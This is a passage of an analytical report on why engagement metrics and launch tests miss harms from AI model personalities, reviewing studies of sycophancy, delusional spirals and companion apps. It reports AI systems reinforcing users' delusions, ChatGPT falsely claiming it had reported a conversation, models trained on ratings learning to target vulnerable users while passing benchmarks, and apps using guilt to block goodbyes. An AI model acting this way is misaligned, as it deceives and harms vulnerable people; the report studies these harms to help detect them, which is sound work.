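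Of the extensions, this approach looks the most promising for a lab, since it allows for a change that keeps acting and that works through routes nobody measured. It still needs past experiments that resemble the new one. Two changes could raise activity by the same amount in the first 20 days, one by making an assistant more useful and the other by making it more flattering. If all the past experiments had tested changes that made the assistant more useful, the method would treat the flattering change as if it had done the same.

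Fifty-five days may also be too short. A later Pandora experiment changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. A period long enough to measure the effect on one outcome may therefore be too short for another, even when the change and the users are the same.

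### What a lab would need to predict wellbeing

None of these studies used an index to predict wellbeing. Athey and colleagues predicted employment and earnings, and the studies at Netflix, WeChat and DoorDash predicted the companies' own metrics. To use an index for wellbeing, a lab would first have to measure wellbeing months after a change, because no statistical method can be fitted to predict an outcome that is missing from the past data.

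Above all, the lab would need past experiments that randomly assigned users to assistants with different personalities for months and tracked the users' wellbeing. Surveys of ordinary users would not be enough, because people who are lonely or distressed may use an assistant differently from the start. The experiments would also need to include cases where engagement rose and wellbeing fell. If the two had always moved together, the lab could not test whether its index detects the surrogate paradox.

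The small number of experiments is a serious obstacle. Netflix had 200 tests and DoorDash had 196, but Meta tested only eight versions of its chat model in the nine months after launch. Even if Meta had measured wellbeing six months after each test, eight experiments could barely support an index with three or four early measures.

The lab would also need early measures that respond to the ways a character can hurt people. These might include how often the assistant agrees with false beliefs, or whether users are seeing less of their friends. Such measures will be noisy, but Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) show how to build an index from many noisy measures of a few underlying states. A lab could use their method to combine imperfect signs of dependence, for example. It would still have to assume that the underlying states account for the whole effect of the change.

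Where a lab can measure wellbeing directly but only imprecisely, it need not choose between that measurement and the engagement figures. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers the case where a company observes the outcome it cares about, but most tests are too small to detect an effect on it. Chou recommends basing the decision on a weighted average:

blend = a × (estimated effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (estimated effect on the true outcome)

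The weight a should be larger the more closely the proxy tracked the true outcome in past experiments, and should shrink towards zero as the test gets bigger. A lab with no such experiments would have no evidence for giving engagement any weight as a measure of wellbeing.

With even a few long experiments, a lab could start checking a surrogate index by building it from some of them and testing it on the others. The most important check is whether the index gets the sign right when engagement and wellbeing move in opposite directions. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a few long experiments are very valuable for testing an index, even when there are too few to build one. If the index predicted a benefit in just one experiment where a popular character left users worse off, that would be enough to show that the lab should not rely on it for that kind of change.

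## Why can even a long engagement test miss a reinforced delusion?

A longer test or a good surrogate index can help a lab predict more accurately how much people will use an assistant in six months. Neither reveals harm if the people harmed are among the most enthusiastic users. This can happen with delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite contrary evidence. An assistant reinforces a delusion by agreeing with it, elaborating on it or supplying apparent proof.

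### How a delusion can raise engagement

In the earlier example, a man who thought his neighbours were spying on him looked like a keen user. When the assistant agrees with him, he has more to talk about, and if his friends are sceptical, he has fewer other people to discuss it with. He gives the replies a thumbs-up because he believes them. As long as he keeps believing them, a longer test only adds more weeks of good figures.

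OpenAI's first warning of such cases was a wave of emails that looked like praise. In March 2025, people wrote to Sam Altman and other leaders that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times investigation that also covered the HH launch, reports that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Some users came back daily, for many hours at a time.

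An invented example shows how little reinforced delusions would change a test's results. Each group has 100,000 users, who each send an average of 20 messages a week. The new version draws ten more people into delusions, and each of them sends 1,000 extra messages a week. Weekly messages rise by 10,000, or 0.5%. The return rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points, and only if all ten would otherwise have stopped using the assistant.

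Some of the ten will eventually quit, perhaps because they recognise what has happened or because they go into hospital. A long test would record this, but losing all ten would lower the return rate by only 0.01 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop from a return rate of 40%, the lab would need about 377 million users per group. The harm therefore slightly improves the figures at first, and the later drop is too small to detect.

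Engagement figures can also make a safer personality look like a failure. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. GPT-5's tone may not have been the main reason it wasn't connecting with users.

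### What users of Claude rated highly

The largest study of this problem comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

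This severe form occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. The severe forms of the other two risks were rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one.

Most of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs escalated as users asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were spying on the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude rarely invented the false belief itself and more often agreed with what the user already suspected.

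To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that was not their own received one much less often than average. Many of these users expressed regret, some soon after sending a message that Claude had written for them.

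This contrast suggests that ratings can reveal harm that users recognise, such as a quarrel after a badly judged message. But a user who comes to believe in a false conspiracy has no reason to complain about the assistant he thinks helped him uncover it. If he never changes his mind, his rating after six months will be as misleading as his rating on the first day.

The ratings don't prove that validation caused the approval. People who seek reassurance may be more generous raters, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. The pattern held across topics, so it isn't just a result of people rating personal conversations higher than technical ones. But only some users leave ratings, and each rating covered a whole conversation rather than a single reply.

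The prevalence figures also have limits. The researchers looked at single conversations, so they could not follow users across days or check what happened afterwards. They usually measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm. Their classifiers made mistakes, although more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Other assistants attract different users and behave differently, so the rates may not apply to ChatGPT.

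Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, had Claude answer each one 32 times and used a preference model to choose among the answers. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and using it did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Training on broader criteria may therefore be safer than training on raw thumbs-ups, but it did not remove the problem.

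### Allan Brooks's three weeks

Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in May 2025. It persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that the episode lasted around three weeks, which works out to about 14 hours a day. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped Brooks stop believing the delusion.

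Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts from Brooks and analysed more than a million words of them. Adler (2025) recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn the US National Security Agency about flaws in the internet and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. It also told him that signals from his future self were evidence that he could not die.

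By then OpenAI had reverted from HH to GG. In a test of either version, Brooks would have looked like an ideal user by engagement metrics. He would have scored seven days out of seven on Meta's measure of engagement breadth, and his messages would have raised his group's average depth. A month-long test would have included the end of the episode, but the engagement data would have shown it only as one very active user becoming less active.

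When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It told him that it had done so and that human reviewers would treat the case as a serious incident, but it had no way to make such a report. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and suggested that he give bad answers a thumbs-down. OpenAI would have learned very little about the severity of his experience from a few thumbs-downs after 300 hours of conversation.

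A different measurement could have flagged the conversation while it was happening. In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT published a set of classifiers for studying users' emotional wellbeing, and Adler later applied some of them to Brooks's chats. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism noted that OpenAI had not said whether it was using these tools. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

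These classifiers assessed the assistant's behaviour, so they could have flagged the harm before Brooks recognised it. But one sample from a known bad case cannot show how well they would work in general. If they also flagged most replies to people planning a wedding, they would be of little use for finding delusions. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress.

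### How a delusion builds from message to message

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and one participant had died by suicide. Where the researchers knew the model, it was usually GPT-4o. The researchers drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, had a language model apply them and checked a sample by hand.

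The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5%, they said the user or the user's ideas had great significance. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method for travelling faster than light. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

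The researchers then counted how many more messages followed each one in a conversation. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users they had grand significance. These are correlations, and people may turn to romance because they have already settled in for a long talk. But in a launch test, any rise in such messages would probably have come with a rise in engagement.

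Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same chats to estimate who was influencing whom. They labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. In their model, every such message makes later ones more likely, and its influence fades as the conversation goes on:

influence after n turns = β × 0.5^(n/h)

Here β is the influence's initial strength and h is its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fall by half. Strength is in log-odds, where each extra unit multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The last column applies the formula to their estimates.

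| Influence | Strength at the start | Half-life in turns | Strength after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly at first, but the effect almost vanished within three turns. Once the chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, and this was on average the largest of the four influences over whole conversations. If a user sends new delusional messages before the effects of earlier ones have faded, the effects add up. A test that gives an assistant one strange claim and grades one reply would miss this accumulation.

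A model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the chats much better than one without that influence. This is evidence, but not proof, that chatbots do more than echo their users. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless week, could make a user both more receptive to the chatbot's ideas and more likely to express delusions a few messages later. All 19 people had reported harm, so the estimates may not apply to the many users who try out an odd idea and drop it.

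### Do chatbots cause delusions or worsen an existing illness?

Journalists often call these episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots can cause it in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis, then turned to it for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, and came to believe he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently strengthened these beliefs. He was hospitalized, and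 seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. A one-week test at the start of those eight weeks would probably have recorded a student getting help with his thesis.

But a single case cannot show what would have happened without ChatGPT. First episodes of mania often occur in early adulthood, and a person who is becoming manic may sleep little and talk a great deal. His heavy use could have been an early symptom. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day, including satellites and websites, into their delusions for more than a century. On this view, a chatbot may supply the subject of a delusion without causing the illness. In another case, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*,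 drugs were a more obvious trigger.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle position, in which a person's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and mistakes. This view fits the evidence best because it can explain why most users avoid this harm and why the chatbot's behaviour still seems to matter. The vulnerable group may not be tiny. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it includes people prone to delusional thinking, who make up 5% to 15% of the population according to studies.

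The best hospital data come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that cases linked to AI were rare overall. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases found were in patients having their first episode of psychosis. This could be because chatbots triggered some first episodes, or because people in the confusing early stages of an illness are especially likely to ask a chatbot what is happening to them.

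A lab can test a new character without settling this dispute. If delusions start or deepen in clearly more users of the new version during a randomised test, that version is responsible, whether it made healthy people ill or ill people worse. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to test whether it feeds delusions. Yet companies already assign users at random to different characters when they test for engagement, as OpenAI did with HH. They could learn about delusions from the same tests if they measured the right outcome.

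### How many users would a direct measure need?

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania, and that about 0.07% of weekly users showed such signs. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 560,000 people a week.

This figure gives a starting point for working out how large a test would need to be, but it is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harms. It includes people who were already ill and came to ChatGPT for help, and OpenAI warned that the figure might change materially as its methods improved.

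Let p₁ be the share of users with such signs in the control group and p₂ the share in the treatment group. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about this many users:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Share in control group | Share in treatment group | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
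| 0.07% | 0.14% (doubles) | 34,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.084% (20% rise) | 616,000 |
| 0.07% | 0.077% (10% rise) | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 (doubles) | 2.4 million |

The third row is relevant to the dispute about causes. If nine in ten of the people with these signs would have had them whatever assistant they used, a new character that doubled the number of cases the assistant causes would raise the total by only 10%. The last row covers only new cases, assuming that 1 in 100,000 users develops a delusion during the test.

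The largest labs could run even a test with 2.4 million users per group, since two such groups would make up less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's current weekly users. In the last row, the test would expose about 24 extra people to harm, while releasing the same character to a billion users would harm about 10,000 over the same period. A company with a million users could detect a doubling from 0.07%, but not a 20% rise. Academic trials are far too small. A trial with 1,000 participants would on average include fewer than one person with such signs, and its average effects would reveal little about delusions.

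Measuring the harm directly matters far more here than running a longer test. Suppose a new character raises the number of people in crisis from 10 to 20 in every 100,000. A direct count could detect this with about 235,000 users per group. If the ten extra people all stopped using the assistant, detecting the harm from the return rate would take 377 million users per group, as calculated earlier. OpenAI had enough users in April 2025, but it later admitted that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

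### What happens when the classifier makes mistakes

The table assumes that the lab knows exactly which users are in crisis. In practice, software has to search millions of conversations for them, and it will miss some and wrongly flag other users. Its sensitivity is the share of users in crisis that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users that it doesn't flag.

Out of 100,000 users, 70 have signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% would flag 56 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 100 of the other 99,930 users, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms. If a new character doubled the number of real cases to 140, the classifier would flag 112 of them, plus about 100 false alarms. The total would rise from about 156 to 212, so a doubling would look like a 36% increase. To detect it, the lab would need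 about 92,000 users per group instead of 34,000.

For rarer outcomes, false alarms far outnumber real cases. If new delusions doubled from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the number of flags would rise by only 0.8%, and the lab would need about 250 million users per group to detect the increase. Clinicians could solve most of this problem by reading the flagged conversations and discarding the false alarms. If they made no mistakes, 2.9 million users per group would be enough, and they would have about 6,000 flagged users to review. But clinicians sometimes disagree. When OpenAI asked experts whether replies to people in distress were acceptable, the experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

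OpenAI's estimate has the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users, those errors would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% it reported. The real figure could also be higher, because a person may hide a delusion or describe it in terms the software does not recognise.

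Random errors make a real difference between groups harder to see, but errors that depend on the assistant's character can create a false one. A chattier assistant may lead people to write more, giving the classifier more chances to flag each of them by mistake. An assistant that responds coldly to strange beliefs may lead people to stop mentioning them, which would reduce the number of flags even if nobody was any better. To rule this out, the lab would have to measure the classifier's errors separately in each group.

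### Models that learn whom to flatter

Even a good test of sycophancy can miss harm if the assistant treats vulnerable users differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to do this from users' ratings alone. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one set of conversations, users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist, for example about being tempted to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some gave good ratings when the assistant encouraged them to give in to such temptations.

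When only 2% of the users were of this second kind, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. No one had told it to distinguish between the two groups. It learned to because doing so earned the most thumbs-ups.

An average can hide such a change almost completely. Suppose an assistant encourages bad ideas in 5% of relevant conversations, and training raises this to 90% among the most susceptible 2% of users while leaving it at 5% for everyone else. The overall rate rises to only 6.7%. Standard benchmarks might miss even that increase, because their prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. The models from the 2% experiment scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

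Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in a ticket-booking task where the booking system failed, the assistant stopped lying that the booking had succeeded and began talking users out of the trip instead.

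Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, who revealed their weaknesses more plainly than most people would. Their result shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not that it has done so in any released assistant. HH's training did include ratings from real users, so it could have learned to tell different kinds of user apart. To find out whether it had, OpenAI would have had to compare its replies to each kind.

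## What have trials lasting weeks found about character and users?

The main published trials of an assistant's character lasted three or four weeks, which is longer than most launch tests but shorter than the 21 months people spent with GPT-4o. The researchers also asked about loneliness, attachment and contact with friends, so their results can show whether a character that people liked at first later benefited them.

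### An assistant at five levels of friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly an assistant behaved like a friend. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations, and so its behaviour, in one direction:

steered activations = original activations + λ × v

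Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. With λ above zero, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user's life. With λ below zero, it was formal and distant. Kirk and colleagues call these behaviours relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding. They preferred a vector to a system prompt partly because users can persuade a prompted model to change its style. When simulated users asked for a different style, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

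The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to be representative of the population. The researchers randomly assigned each person a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Each person then talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (the person's own emotional life or UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier chats. Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. Dropout did not differ between the groups, so unhappy people leaving one version are unlikely to explain the results.

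### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but one can change without the other. For example, a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year but still crave them as much as ever.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each chat how engaging and likeable the assistant was. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, or how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. The table compares relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models on scales from 0 to 100.

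| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2, not significant | No clear change |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, slightly faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

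The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, as in a novelty effect, and ratings of the distant models rose by 0.19, as in a primacy effect. If both trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after another 11 or 12 sessions, but it could also have settled at a few points.

Separation distress moved the other way. The average difference and the trends imply a gap of about 5 points after the first week and 7 after the fourth. The evidence that the gap widened is weaker than the evidence that it exists, because the difference in growth was only just significant. Most of the rise also came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the assistant and may have been sad that the study was ending.

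To check participants' self-reports, the researchers let them spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the assistant, and about 44% did. But the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly on average, so this test gives little support to the claim that friendliness caused the attachment.

For 23% of participants, wanting rose over time while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of dependency, though it isn't a diagnosis of addiction. The 23% is hard to interpret alone, because about a quarter of people would show the pattern if both trends were random and unrelated. Comparing groups is more informative. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was one more for every 11.

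### More friendliness is not always more popular

The researchers tested five doses, so they could plot outcomes against the strength of the treatment, which is called a dose-response curve. Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the assistant less and were less attached to it.

Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 to see where existing products fall on this curve. The typical 2025 model behaved like their steered model at a λ of about 0.28, and the trend was upward. A developer who moved from 0.28 to 0.5 would therefore probably see engagement and attachment rise together. If the developer then moved to 1, users' ratings would fall and the developer would go back, avoiding the most gushing character but settling on the one that users become most attached to.

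The steered model's score on standard sycophancy tests, by contrast, rose steadily from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. If approval rises and then falls as λ increases, that might help explain why users mocked HH and tolerated GG, but nobody has placed either version on this scale.

### No gain in health after a month

Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a chat by 2.5 points more than distant ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. Before and after the trial, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact. Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). Giving the model a memory made no difference either.

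People who discussed their emotions with the AI for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether this was a harm or a missed benefit, the researchers compared both groups with people in a second trial. That trial gave 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool one session with the AI, and about 87% returned to answer questions again after a month without it. People who had talked about emotions all month were no worse off than this single-session group, while those who had talked about policy were better off. Emotional chats may therefore have taken the place of something more useful without doing direct damage.

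That conclusion is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, and someone who signs up for a month of daily chats may differ from someone who signs up for a single chat. The single-exposure trial is stronger evidence on its own, since λ was random within it. A month after a single session, relationship-seeking had no significant effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship or on their belief that AI is conscious. After a month of repeated use, it had raised that intention by 5.8 points and strengthened that belief by 4.9 points, changes that a one-off laboratory session would have missed.

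### Three weeks with a sycophantic adviser

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy more directly. The study randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to four groups. Three groups each used a different version of GPT-4o, which supported the user's views, presented several perspectives without taking sides, or questioned the user's reasoning. The fourth had no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. In the AI groups, 84% of people completed every session, and 90% of the no-AI group completed both surveys.

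People who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

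The result is less secure than a main finding because the researchers preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. Only one of their four main outcomes changed. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one (d = 0.19). Sycophancy had no significant effect on how well people felt other humans understood them, on their intellectual humility or on whether they rated themselves above average. Participants spent as much time with others as before, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

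Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic assistant changed the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not how understood they felt, so something else could have caused both the smaller gap and the lower satisfaction.

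Participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the three weeks. In Kirk's trial, a similar measure of feeling understood and connected fell by 1.7 points a week. The trials differed in their questions, topics and models, and befriending someone is not the same as agreeing with them. Still, the increase in the first trial means a lab cannot count on flattery losing its appeal over time.

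In a separate study, 500 people had short chats with all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with a third for an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI used similar side-by-side choices to help judge the April 2025 update.

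### What a single sycophantic chat does

The best-known experiments on sycophancy lasted only one session. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Two experiments with imagined conflicts, involving 1,605 people, gave similar results.

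Cheng and colleagues call this greater readiness to return "dependence", but they did not follow anyone long enough to see whether people came back or came to need the assistant. Their comparison also makes the effect of flattery look larger than it would against a neutral assistant, since some of the difference may come from the criticism in the other group. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a single-session study with 1,099 people and a neutral comparison. They found no increase in blame towards the other person and no drop in willingness to see that person's side.

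For a product team, the direction of the results matters more than their size. The eight exchanges made people less inclined to repair a relationship, but also raised perceived quality, trust and intention to return. A launch test that measured only the last three would have favoured the endorsing model.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI had evidence about character and wellbeing before it released HH. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial of ChatGPT. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a professional-sounding voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics, which made nine groups.

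Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the trial, for which they received $100, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Each of the nine groups kept at least 99 people, so no single condition seems to have driven participants away in large numbers. But losing three in five people is a serious weakness, because those who found the chatbot upsetting or useless may have been the most likely to leave.

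The most quoted result is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. This is a correlation, since participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone having a bad month may talk more because of it. The researchers controlled for loneliness at the start, but not for everything that might have happened since. Testing whether heavy use does harm would have required assigning people at random to different amounts of use, such as five minutes or an hour a day. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* also warns that the link is not causal.

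The randomised comparisons were more favourable to the engaging voice. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. At equal usage, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than people who used text on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. These differences are tiny, and comparing people at equal usage weakens the randomisation, because the voice affected how long they talked. People who spend 15 minutes a day with the neutral voice may differ in many ways from people who spend that long with the engaging one.

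Even so, Fang and colleagues found no sign that the more engaging voice left people worse off overall, which is evidence against treating every rise in engagement as a warning. That evidence is limited because the researchers didn't measure dependence until the end of week one and could have missed any that developed in the first few days. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the small average fall in loneliness over the month.

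### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

A character can also raise engagement by making it harder for users to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps in 1,200 short conversations, with GPT-4o playing the user and saying goodbye at the end of each. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or a teaser to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never did this.

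The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.2 further messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. The most effective manipulative reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", after which people sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of this effect, but enjoyment explained none of it. Anger helped explain why people replied to the clingier messages. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

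In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell and about the same, 43, after the curiosity hook. It was 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after a message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. If people acted on these intentions, a retention test lasting months would catch the needy and coercive messages but not the curiosity hook, which kept people longest. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) adds that curiosity has less effect when people perceive an intent to manipulate them, which would favour hooks that people don't recognise as manipulative.

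These experiments were all single sessions, and people reading about an imaginary app may not know when they would stop using a real one. The experiments show that a message can keep someone using an app for another minute or two, but they don't show that it creates dependence.

Flourish also suggests that a companion can help people without such tactics. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports on a six-week randomised trial of the app among US college students. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes a trial of this kind in which students who had a wellness companion ended with better emotional and general wellbeing than students without one. Because the comparison group had no app, the trial does not show which character works best, but it does show that a null result like Kirk's is not inevitable. The same review cites a study in which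 texting an AI companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

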